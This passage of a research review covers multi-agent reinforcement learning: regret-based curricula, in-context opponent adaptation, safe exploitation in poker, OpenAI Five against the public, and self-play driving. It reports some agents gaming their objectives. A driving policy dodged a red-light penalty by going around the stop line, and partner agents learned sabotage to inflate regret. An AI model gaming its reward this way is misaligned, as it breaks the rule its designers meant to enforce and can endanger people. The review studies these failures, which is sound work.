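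Their method, Sampling for Learnability, tries the agent on about 5,000 random settings, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and trains on an even mixture of these and new random ones, refreshing the list regularly. They tested the resulting agents on 10,000 random solvable settings and compared each method on the settings where it did worst. In single-robot JaxNav, all the methods had similar average success, but learnability did better than PLR and random selection on the worst settings. Selecting settings by true regret, which they could calculate because they allowed only solvable settings, worked about as well as selecting by learnability. This suggests that the problem was inaccurate estimates of regret, not the use of regret to choose settings.

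When four robots shared a space, the regret-based methods did no better than random selection, and selecting by learnability did better than all of them. But each robot was only trying to reach its own goal, so the experiment is weak evidence about training against opponents.

### When regret cannot be reduced

Even exact regret can be misleading when the agent lacks information. Suppose a coin is tossed and hidden under a cup before the agent calls it. If the hidden result counts as part of the setting, the best policy for a "heads" setting always calls heads, so an agent that guesses has a regret of 0.5 that training cannot remove.

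Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, show how training on the highest-regret settings can stall learning. In one of their games, the agent must pull the correct one of 64 levers. In some settings it can see which lever is correct, and it scores 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. In the others it has to guess, and the scores are ten times larger. Guessing averages about −9.7 and the best possible score is 10, so the regret is about 19.7, while regret in the visible settings is never more than 2. An agent trained on the highest-regret settings practised almost only guessing, and it failed even when it could see the correct lever.

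Their remedy, ReMiDi, minimises the largest regret and then fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the settings selected so far. It then searches for the highest regret among settings the agent can tell apart from those, and repeats the process. In the lever game, the trained agent guessed as well as possible when the lever was hidden and was always right when it was visible.

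Beukman and colleagues built their tasks to show the problem, and concede that it has not been a major issue in many earlier benchmarks. Imprecise estimates may have hidden it. In competitive games, irreducible regret can come from the opponents themselves. In a single round of rock-paper-scissors, an agent can't do its best against both an opponent who always plays rock and one who always plays paper, because it can't tell which one it is facing.

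### Multi-agent results from 2025 and 2026

Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, used regret to create new co-players for cooperative games. Regret alone encouraged sabotage, because a partner could raise the agent's regret by working well with its own best response and ruining the game whenever the agent did something else. In a test game with 341 possible states, a partner trained this way was almost certain to sabotage in more than a third of them. Wang and colleagues added a reward for remaining a competent partner from any state reached in training, which brought sabotage close to zero. Their agent then had the highest average score with held-out partners in five of six tasks. They trained it on all past partners equally, because concentrating on the worst ones risked wasting training on irreducible regret.

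Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026), in *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs*, report a poor result for estimated regret. They trained teams of StarCraft units against the game's built-in AI on a sequence of 16 tasks, then fine-tuned them on three held-out maps. In the video-based method, a model watched a recording of the team's latest match and suggested the next task. The final win rates were:

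| How training tasks were chosen | 10 marines against 11 | 3 Stalkers against 4 Zealots | 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier tasks | 40% | 4% | 16% |
| At random | 49% | 0% | 59% |
| PLR with positive value loss | 4% | 0% | 3% |
| PLR with Maximum Monte Carlo | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| By a model watching video | 53% | 84% | 76% |

Teams trained on tasks with high estimated regret did worse than teams with no earlier training. Pantè and colleagues argue that a score can fail to show that a team is close to winning, such as when it builds a large lead and then plays badly. They didn't test learnability, which would also have been zero for a team that never won. The regret-based curricula also contained little variety, which matters more with 16 tasks than with a buffer of thousands.

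A simple rule for choosing opponents can also do well. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), agents learned a card game by playing either their current selves or past copies. With the stronger of two learning methods, agents trained against their current selves won 43.5% of games against the best of three fixed programs, while those trained against past copies won 40.6%. With the other method, agents trained by self-play won more games against that program (32.5%) than agents trained against the program itself (29.9%). A matched opponent seems to have been more useful for training than a consistently strong one, though the test covered only three programs.

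*Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) applies the learnability formula to opponents. Its league weights each opponent by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's recent win rate against it, and spreads 10% of matches evenly across all opponents. Against three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, it would play about 22%, 56% and 22% of its matches. AlphaStar's weighting would give the hardest opponent about three quarters of the matches. Under the learnability rule, the agent therefore plays mostly close matches, but an opponent that always wins gets little more than its share of the evenly spread matches. If that opponent exploits a real weakness, the agent gets little practice at fixing it.

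## Can an agent adapt to an opponent during play, and is it safe to?

An agent will eventually meet a player unlike any it trained against, however well its training opponents were chosen. It can keep to a fixed equilibrium policy, which at least ties on average in a fair two-player zero-sum game but wins little from weak players. Its developers can fine-tune its network against the new player, but XLand's agents needed 100 million more training steps for each new task. The agent can also adapt within the match, using only its memory. This is much faster than fine-tuning, but it gives the opponent some control over the agent, whose play now depends on what the opponent does.

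### Learning while the weights stay fixed

Suppose an agent plays many matches of rock-paper-scissors, each against a new opponent that favours one move, and nothing tells the agent which move it is. No single move does well across all the matches. Training therefore favours weights that make the agent's next move depend on what the opponent has played so far. Once training ends, the weights $\phi$ never change again, but the history $h_t$ of observations, actions and rewards grows with every round:

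$$a_t \sim \pi_\phi(\,\cdot \mid h_t)$$

The same network that starts a rock-paper-scissors match with random moves will mostly play paper after its opponent plays rock several times in a row. Slow training has produced a fast learning procedure that runs in the network's memory. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning, or in-context learning when they focus on the memory.

### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

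Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, used this method to train DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA. They extended XLand with rules about how objects combine. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come near each other. A task could hide some of its rules, so the agent had to experiment. In training, it had one to six trials at each task, and each trial lasted 10 to 40 seconds. The simulator reset the world between trials but not the agent's memory, so a failed trial could help with the next one.

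AdA's score rose with extra trials on more than 80% of 1,000 held-out single-player tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, although the players reported lag that may have lowered their scores. In one of these tasks, AdA tried combinations of objects until it found the right one, and by the eighth trial it scored almost as well as a version fine-tuned on the test tasks.

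Larger networks and longer memories both raised AdA's scores, and they helped more when the agent had more trials, so they improved adaptation more than first attempts. When Bauer and colleagues enlarged the training pool from 200 million tasks to 25 billion, networks of the same size did better, especially on the tasks where they scored lowest, and the larger network gained more. Choosing tasks by estimated regret also worked much better than choosing them at random. But the agent could only adapt for about as long as its training had prepared it to. After training with at most six trials, it stopped improving after 13 trials. Training with up to 24 trials and a longer memory let it keep improving for more than half an hour.

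The tests with co-players were much narrower. A separate version of AdA trained on a mixture of single-player tasks and two-player tasks in which both players had the same goal. It improved with extra trials on almost 90% of held-out tasks, and two copies learned to divide the work. Its only partners in these tests were a copy of itself and a policy that acted at random, so it never played with an unfamiliar partner whose habits it could learn. AdA is good evidence that an agent can discover hidden rules within an episode, but it never had to adapt to an opponent.

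*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) tested play with unfamiliar partners more directly. The researchers trained partners with different hidden preferences and a best-response agent for each. They then trained a network to predict the best-response agent's next action from records of earlier episodes. In a cooking game and a football simulator, the network worked better with unseen partners than agents from population training or agents fine-tuned during the test did. These games were also cooperative, so the partners had no reason to mislead the network.

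### Inferring the co-player in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, studied agents whose interests conflict. Their game was the iterated prisoner's dilemma, which is general-sum. In each of 100 rounds, both players choose to cooperate or defect:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
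|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 1 each | −1 for you, 2 for the other |
| **You defect** | 2 for you, −1 for the other | 0 each |

Defecting always earns a player one more point in the current round, but both do better if they cooperate throughout.

Each learning agent played half its matches against another learning agent and half against a simple program drawn at random. Each program consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents were not told what kind of co-player they faced and had to infer it from the moves. Agents trained this way came to cooperate with one another.

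Weis and colleagues then removed parts of the design. Agents that trained only against another learning agent ended up defecting. Agents that met the full pool also defected if they were told at the start of each match whether they faced a learner or a program, and which program it was. Variety alone was not enough to produce cooperation, and agents seem to have needed a reason to work out who they were playing. The researchers conclude that agents without diverse opponents have no incentive to acquire general in-context learning. This explanation is reasonable, but the comparison measured cooperation rather than how well agents identified unfamiliar opponents. For one of the two learning algorithms, removing the programs from the pool also changed the data used to pretrain the network.

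An agent trained only against the random programs provides more direct evidence. Within a match, it quickly moved towards the best response to whichever program it faced. Weis and colleagues then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion: cooperating just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the other player, and defecting the rest of the time.

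A simplified extorter shows how this works. It always defects after its co-player defects, and cooperates 60% of the time after its co-player cooperates. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Each time the co-player cooperates, it loses 1 point and gets back an average of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 in the next round. Its best response is to always cooperate, for a net gain of 0.2 points a round. The extorter then averages 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 points a round. Because the co-player has adapted correctly, it receives a seventh of what the extorter does. A co-player that always defected would earn nothing, but it would also give the extorter no reason to keep defecting against a cooperator.

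In the experiment, an extorter trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm averaged about 1.25 points a round against a frozen adapter, more than the 1 point it would have earned from mutual cooperation. Given these payoffs, the adapter averaged at most 0.5 points.

When two extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. With the standard algorithm, some pairs later fell back into mutual defection. When cooperation lasts, being open to extortion helps both agents. This cannot happen in a zero-sum game, where an adapting agent loses whatever its opponent gains by steering it.

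### How to trap an agent that adapts

Take a rock-paper-scissors agent that looks at its opponent's last five moves and plays whatever beats the most frequent one. Against a player who favours rock it does very well. Suppose it opens with paper and meets an opponent who knows its rule:

| Rounds | Opponent plays | Agent plays | Opponent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Rock | Paper | −5 |
| 6–8 | Scissors | Paper | +3 |
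| 9–11 | Paper | Rock | +3 |
| 12–14 | Rock | Scissors | +3 |

The opponent deliberately loses the first five rounds to teach the agent to play paper. It then wins with scissors until scissors becomes the most frequent move in the agent's memory. The agent then switches to rock, and the opponent switches to paper. The opponent can repeat this cycle indefinitely, so it wins every round after the fifth and finishes a 100-round match 90 points ahead.

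McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, point out that more complicated models still have this weakness, because each must assume something about how opponents behave. But a player that doesn't adapt can also do poorly. In the rock-paper-scissors competition from which they took their test programs, the player that chose at random came 20th out of 25.

### How much an agent can safely risk

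McCracken and Bowling's solution is to give the agent a limited allowance for losses. In each round it picks the policy that its model rates highest, among those that a worst-case opponent could beat by no more than $\varepsilon_t$ on average. The allowance then changes with the result:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + f(t+1) + V_t - v$$

Here $V_t$ is the average score of the agent's policy against the move the opponent made, $v$ is the equilibrium score, and $f$ is a small extra allowance that shrinks over time. In rock-paper-scissors $v$ is 0, and McCracken and Bowling use $f(t) = 1/t$, starting with $\varepsilon_1 = 1$.

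If the model's recommended move is paper, the agent can therefore play it with certainty in the first round. If the opponent plays rock, the allowance rises to 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, and the agent can keep playing paper. If the opponent plays scissors, the allowance falls to 0.5, and the agent must play closer to uniformly at random. Over 1,000 rounds, the agent can lose at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1000, or about 7.5 points, on average, and it could win nearly 1,000 from a player who always chooses rock. When McCracken and Bowling added this rule to 24 competition programs, 15 scored significantly better and none scored significantly worse. The guarantee doesn't protect the agent's winnings, because an opponent can lose on purpose until the allowance grows and then win the points back.

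*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) sets a stricter standard, under which the agent's expected total may never fall below what equilibrium play guarantees. The agent may then risk only what its opponent has already given away, as Jeary and Turrini (2023) explain in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*. In effect, the allowance starts at zero and there is no $f$. One of Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms plays a best response to its model of the opponent whenever that response's exploitability is within the allowance, and an equilibrium policy otherwise.

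By this standard, an agent cannot safely exploit an opponent who always plays rock, because that opponent still ties on average against uniform play, the only equilibrium. An agent can safely exploit an opponent only if the opponent makes mistakes that lose points even to some equilibrium policy. Ganzfried and Sandholm call these mistakes gifts. Suppose the game had a fourth move that lost to the other three. An opponent who played it once against uniform play would give the agent one point. The agent could then play paper with certainty for one round, because at worst it would lose that point again. In poker, folding an unbeatable hand is a gift.

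The two standards differ only by a small expected loss, but an agent must be allowed that loss to profit from an opponent who always plays rock. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) proves that a learner in repeated zero-sum games can exploit weak strategies with "essentially no expected risk".

### Responses that hedge against a wrong model

An agent that is allowed to risk a limited loss still has to find the best policy within that limit. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) note in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* that searching all such policies is infeasible even in moderately sized games, and they propose restricted Nash responses instead. The agent solves a modified game in which its opponent must follow the agent's model of it with probability $p$ and may play anything otherwise. The response is the agent's strategy in the equilibrium of that game.

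If the model is "always rock", the responses are:

| $p$ | Agent's policy | Average win against rock | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 1/3 each | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Above 2/3 | Paper | 1 | 1 |

The middle policy wins twice as much against rock as it can lose to a best response. A simpler hedge, playing paper a third of the time and uniformly otherwise, has the same exploitability of 1/3 but wins only 1/3 against rock. The restricted response does better because it moves probability away from scissors, the worst move against rock, while keeping enough rock to limit its losses if the opponent switches to scissors. Johanson and colleagues prove that every restricted Nash response does at least as well against the model as any other policy that is no more exploitable.

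They tested the method on two-player limit Texas Hold'em. A60 was a very weak program, and the scores are in thousandths of a small bet per hand:

| Policy | Against A60 | Worst result against seven other programs | Average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to a model of A60 | 2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| Restricted Nash response to the same model | 582 | −45 | 78 |
| Approximate equilibrium | 93 | 0 | 56 |

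Against one of the programs it wasn't built for, the best response lost almost as much as the 750 a player loses by folding every hand. The restricted response won almost three quarters less than the best response against A60 but lost little to any opponent. Johanson and colleagues also built an adaptive player that chose among four restricted responses during a 1,000-hand match. It won more from two programs of unknown design than the approximate equilibrium did. A version that chose among best responses did poorly against the same two programs.

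### What remains hard in large games

These guarantees start from a known equilibrium. No-limit Texas Hold'em has about $10^{161}$ decision points, so programs solve a simplified version, which produces an exploitable policy. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, argue that the usual standard of safety is too strict in such games, because even a policy that doesn't try to exploit anyone fails it. Jeary and Turrini instead guarantee that the agent will do no worse than the worst case of its starting policy. This is achievable, but the guarantee is weak if the starting policy is weak. Their algorithm also needs an exact best response to compute the worst case of each policy it considers. It assumes that the agent sees the opponent's cards after every hand, although folded cards stay hidden in real poker.

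Evidence about the opponent is also scarce during play, whereas Johanson and colleagues usually built each model from five million observed hands. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, judges that opponent modelling has had quite limited success in games with hidden information.

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes an agent that adapts to its opponent in games small enough for exact calculation. The agent counts how often its opponent takes each action in similar situations, and acts on a difference from equilibrium only when it is unlikely to be due to chance. It then computes a restricted response and plays it only if the response's exact exploitability is within a budget. An error in its model of the opponent can therefore reduce the agent's winnings but can't push its expected loss over the budget.

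In Leduc poker, with a budget of 0.15 chips a hand, the agent won an average of 0.209 chips a hand from 24 flawed opponents by the end of 800-hand matches. A player with perfect knowledge of each opponent would have won 1.169. Li and Huang also tried a version of the rock-paper-scissors trap, in which an opponent shows a consistent weakness and then switches to a best response against the agent. The agent lost 0.009 chips a hand, while the same system without a budget lost 1.25. But the budget applies to each hand separately, so it would permit an expected loss of 120 chips over 800 hands.

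The agent also adapted slowly. Twelve of the opponents differed slightly from equilibrium at every decision instead of making one obvious mistake. The agent had enough evidence to act against only one of them after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. If an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10%, confirming the difference requires about 1,000 observations, but 800 hands provide only a few dozen for each type of situation.

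An agent like AdA can learn from far fewer attempts because training has taught it what to expect, but nothing limits its losses when those expectations are wrong.

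## Does the robustness hold when the other players are people?

Most opponents in the experiments so far were other programs. From 18 to 21 April 2019, anyone on the internet could play against OpenAI Five, a program that had just beaten the world champions at the video game Dota 2. OpenAI (2019) set up these matches to find out how exploitable the program was. OpenAI already knew that clever strategies could beat an earlier one-on-one bot.

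### OpenAI Five against the public

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other team's base. OpenAI Five played as a team of five copies of one network. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes ten months of training in which the network played against its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the rest. Training also randomised the characters in each game and the items they bought. The program could play only 17 of the game's 117 characters.

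In the public matches, the program won 99.4% of its 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. Twenty-nine teams beat it, for a total of 42 losses. Its wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, some before play had properly begun. Excluding those, it won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%.

These players knew what they were facing and could share what they learned, unlike the people who played against an anonymous AlphaStar. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the program won 458 games before its first loss. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said the community had catalogued its weaknesses but had not found the easy exploits that hand-programmed bots suffer from.

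One team found a method that worked repeatedly and took ten of the 42 human victories, as Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports. In those ten straight wins, according to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*, the players avoided group fights and attacked along separate routes. They killed the program's computer-controlled soldiers before these could reach the team's base, because buildings are much harder to destroy without such soldiers nearby. They also used invisibility to escape and to attack buildings, and the program was slow to defend its main building. Brockman thought the program could have learned to deal with invisibility, but he called its hand-scripted parts a weakness that more training would not remove.

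A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand tries, so this team had probably become a clear favourite. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes that the program did not learn during the event, so a strategy that worked once could keep working. The 99.4% win rate is strong evidence of average-case robustness against people, but the ten straight losses show that the program could be exploited. The average team played just over two games, so the win rate is little evidence of how many teams could have found a weakness with more practice.

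People also played 35,466 games with OpenAI Five as a teammate. It had trained only alongside copies of itself, and OpenAI was surprised by how well it worked with people. Testers said they felt supported. But teammates in Dota 2 want the same result, so cooperation is easier for them than for road users, who compete for space while trying not to hit one another.

### Why equilibrium play does not protect a driver

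In a fair two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy at least ties on average against any opponent, even one that learned a different equilibrium. Driving offers no such guarantee, because it is general-sum and one driver's mistake can hurt both. Suppose two cars reach a junction at the same moment, one on a main road and one on a side road. They might score as follows, with the main-road driver's points first:

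| | Side-road driver goes | Side-road driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Main-road driver goes** | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| **Main-road driver waits** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

"The main road goes first" and "the side road goes first" are both equilibria, because neither driver gains by changing alone. Human drivers generally follow the first rule, but a self-play population could settle on the second without lowering its scores, because its members would never crash into one another.

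If one of them drove among people, it would pull out of the side road while a human on the main road kept going, and they would crash and each lose 10 points. On the main road, it would stop for a human who had stopped on the side road, and neither would move. A driver can avoid the crash by always waiting, but two such drivers would never get through the junction. Equilibrium play therefore limits an agent's losses here only if the other driver follows the same equilibrium.

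*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to rewards that many styles of driving can satisfy. An agent rewarded only for reaching its destination safely might learn to drive there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. The paper cites earlier work that found such private conventions in the cooperative card game Hanabi and in Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances. *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

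### Gigaflow's 1.6 billion kilometres

The best-known attempt to train drivers by self-play is Gigaflow, which a team at Apple published in February 2025 in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues). They ran 38,400 simulated worlds with up to 150 road users in each, and one network controlled every road user. The network drove 1.6 billion km in under ten days on a single eight-GPU machine. The run cost less than \$5 per million km, or under about \$8,000 in total.

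There were only eight base maps, with 136 km of road lanes between them, which the simulator stretched, skewed and flipped into 128 variants. Most of the variety came from elsewhere:

- Each road user had random dimensions, from a pedestrian's footprint to a large vehicle's, along with a random destination and random acceleration and steering.
- Traffic lights had random timings, and a fifth of episodes had no working lights at all.
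- Up to 5% of road users sometimes failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply without warning.
- The reward weights differed from one road user to the next, so some drove cautiously and others ran red lights.

For example, the penalty for a collision at speed $v$ (in metres per second) was

$$R_{\text{collision}} = -(\alpha + 0.1\,|v|)$$

with $\alpha$ drawn at random between 0 and 3. At 10 m/s, a crash cost one driver 1 point and another 4. Each agent knew its own weights but not anyone else's, so it had to cope with drivers whose priorities it couldn't see.

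Most driving is uneventful, so the training process also discarded the roughly 80% of steps whose outcome was close to what the network had predicted. A version that kept them did substantially worse on one of the test sets. This resembles how XLand selects useful tasks, but it selects moments within an episode.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the finished policy on three outside benchmarks without further training. It beat the best earlier score on each, and most of those scores came from systems trained or hand-designed for that benchmark.

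| Benchmark | Other road users | Best earlier score | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | Rule-based vehicles and scripted hazards | 88.3 | 94.7 |
| nuPlan | Rule-based vehicles and replayed pedestrians | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | Rule-based vehicles on routes recorded from human drivers | At most 94.3 | 99.2 |

The Waymax figures use a combined score that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes. The researchers judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, a rule-based vehicle drove into the policy's car or the scene began with a collision.

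The main robustness result is more than 3 million km between incidents, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. The paper compares this with a US average of 829,000 km per police-reported crash. But the 3 million km come from a simulation in which every car ran the same policy, with its reward weights set for safety. The test also removed the random variation in how cars responded and in the traffic lights, and made each vehicle look slightly larger to the others. The result therefore measures how well cautious copies of one policy drive together, and the side-road-first population from the junction example could do equally well on such a test.

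A separate benchmark measures how closely simulated traffic matches the recorded behavior of real road users. Gigaflow scored 0.62, the best model trained on human recordings scored 0.66, and the recordings themselves scored 0.72. A policy that never moved scored 0.50. Gigaflow's policy was therefore fairly human-like overall, but the models trained on human data all matched people's choice of speed more closely.

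Some of this human-likeness came from the reward. Gigaflow used no recordings of people, but it rewarded agents for keeping to their lane and penalised them for crossing stop lines at red lights. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms in its reward. The policy didn't have to discover which side of the road to use, because the maps gave each lane a direction and the reward favoured following it.

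### Which traffic rules self-play leaves out

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two policies with a similar method on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the result in a real car. The policies scored 29 and 30 on CARLA's standard test routes, compared with Gigaflow's 93. On Waymax they scored 93.6 and 96.4, compared with Gigaflow's 99.2.

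This is not a clean test of whether Gigaflow's results can be reproduced, because the networks were a tenth of the size, had 57 and 630 years of simulated experience instead of 9,500, and never trained on CARLA's maps. The failures are more informative than the scores because they show which human rules a policy doesn't learn when its reward leaves them out.

The clearest case is giving way, where a driving policy learned to settle who goes first without using the rule that people use. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road, timed so that they would collide if neither slowed down. Both cars ran the same policy. They never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. When the researchers hid the line that marks where side-road traffic must give way, behaviour changed in only one of the 63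 cases.

In CARLA, where the other cars were not copies of the policy, some encounters ended in deadlock. The policy would try to pass a vehicle in front while another was coming towards it, it and the oncoming car would both brake, and neither would make room. Sisask and colleagues list relying too much on other vehicles to cooperate among the policies' main failures.

People on foot fared worse than other drivers. When a pedestrian was waiting at a crossing, the policy stopped in 39% of cases. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14% of cases, drove behind them in 71%, and drove in front of them in 15%. The simulated pedestrians followed fixed paths, so they never stepped back or hesitated when a car came close. Driving behind them worked well in training, but a real person might stop halfway.

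A policy can also satisfy its reward as written while breaking the rule the reward was meant to enforce. The driving policy lost points for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected, the car had gone around the line through the oncoming lane. Most of the others occurred because the two simulators define running a red light differently.

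Sisask and colleagues also varied how much each driver cared about collisions. Drivers in the most careless tenth were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of random pairs would include such a driver. The other driver's level of care made little difference. This suggests that a careful driver trained among careless ones does not learn to avoid all the crashes they cause.

### More variety, or a little human data

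One response to such failures is to make the simulated world more varied. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) object in *TerraZero* that Gigaflow trained on altered versions of a few artificial maps and gave every road user the same physics. Their system takes its maps mainly from recordings of real cities, moves pedestrians, cars and trucks by different rules, and adds construction zones, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers. It uses no human demonstrations. Wu and colleagues report that a single policy ranked first on both a standard nuPlan test and InterPlan, which focuses on rare and difficult interactions.

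They also report that their policies work in cities and datasets they did not train on, and can drive on the left without being explicitly taught to. Since the simulator penalises driving against a lane's direction, the policy may have learned to follow whatever direction the map shows. This transfer is useful, but it is easier than working out an unwritten custom, such as who goes first when a road narrows. *SHRED* (2026) also varies rewards and destinations between drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. It mentions NOMAD, which uses self-play to study transfer between maps.

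The alternative is to show the agent how people drive. But recordings cover a limited range of situations and often give a model no feedback on the consequences of its own actions, as Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*. *SPACeR* therefore keeps self-play instead of relying on imitation alone, and rewards the agent for behaving like a large model of human traffic.

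Cornelisse and colleagues asked how little human data would do. They first trained a network $\tau$ to imitate a small sample of human driving. They then trained a policy $\pi$ by self-play, with a penalty for differing from $\tau$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\big[D(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o))\big]$$

Training minimises $\mathcal{L}$, whose first term is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. In the penalty, $D$ measures how far apart the two policies are after observation $o$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. AlphaStar's training used a similar penalty. The reward was +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

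They tested each policy in 10,000 held-out scenes where all other road users repeated recorded movements:

| Human driving data | Reached the goal safely | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 94.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 96.8% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 97.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 97.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 52 days, mainly imitation without self-play | 65.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

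Thirty minutes of human data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. But the policy left the road more than twice as often, and the share of scenes it completed safely hardly changed. The data specifically improved how the policy dealt with other road users. The policy trained with human data waited for others to pass, while the one trained without it tended to squeeze through narrow gaps.

The junction example suggests why so little data can help. Self-play provides the extensive practice needed to learn to steer and brake. Choosing between two conventions that work equally well takes little evidence, so a small sample of human driving may be enough. But the sample has to contain the convention, and half an hour of ordinary traffic may not include a rare one.

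### Recorded drivers and drivers who react

In the driving studies, the other road users were copies of the policy, rule-based vehicles or recordings. A recording preserves what a person did, including habits that no rule captures, but a recorded driver cannot respond to the car being tested. The recorded driver may hit a stopped car when a real driver would have braked, so replay can overstate how often collisions happen. Replay can also hide problems, because a real driver might swerve when the car does something odd, or learn that it always gives way and start pushing in front of it.

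Rule-based vehicles react only in limited ways. In nuPlan, they follow the centre of their lane and adjust their speed to whatever is ahead. Good results against them are evidence of average-case robustness to orderly traffic.

OpenAI Five's matches involved people who were trying to win, but the matches were between two teams, a setting in which incompatible conventions matter least. Conventions matter a great deal in driving, but the driving results are based on simulated and recorded people. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that claims about the physical world must wait until someone has transferred such policies out of simulation. Sisask and colleagues judge their own collision rates too high for real roads, and their simulator gave the policy a perfect view of everything nearby.

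Companies have begun to use self-play in systems meant for the road. Plus (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, describes using it to rehearse difficult encounters with other drivers. The learned policy generates several paths, and a separate safety layer checks them for collisions and other basic violations before the truck follows one. A good safety record on the road would therefore be evidence about the policy and the safety layer together.

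## Why does open-ended training stall or teach the wrong lesson?

One of the self-play driving policies learned to avoid the penalty for running red lights by steering around the stop line. Open-ended training can go wrong in the same way, by making an agent steadily better at something its designers did not want. It can also stall, so that more training brings no improvement.

### When one side always loses

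An agent learns from differences between results. Policy-gradient methods change a network's weights $\phi$ roughly in proportion to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a\mid h)\big]$$

Here $R$ is the result of a match, $b$ is the agent's average result, and the gradient points towards making the chosen action $a$ more likely after history $h$. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss −1. If the agent wins one match in 100, its average is −0.98, so the win is 1.98 above average and strongly reinforces the actions that led to it. If the agent loses every match, $R$ and $b$ are both always −1 and the update is zero, as it is for an opponent that always wins.

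In evolutionary computing, disengagement happens when one population beats another so consistently that scores no longer guide selection. *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021) illustrates it with two populations of binary strings, "hosts" and "parasites", that compete to contain more ones. Once every parasite beat every host, all hosts scored 0 and all parasites scored 1, so selection within each population became random. Mutation then carried the populations so far apart that they would never have become closely matched again by chance.

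Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues saw something similar in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), where simulated four-legged robots raced towards opposite goals. When each robot trained against the other's newest version, one pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Training against randomly chosen older versions worked much better.

Training against old opponents may not be enough if the two roles are unequal. In *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining* (Hogg, Hyatt and colleagues, 2026), two simulated humanoids play tag, and catching is much easier than escaping. Without a correction, the pursuer won consistently after several hundred rounds. The researchers therefore gave the agent more practice as the evader whenever evaders escaped in fewer than half the matches. There was only one training run, so the size of the benefit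 is uncertain. The league also used AlphaStar's weighting towards harder opponents, but this cannot help an agent that loses to everyone, because all its opponents then get the same weight.

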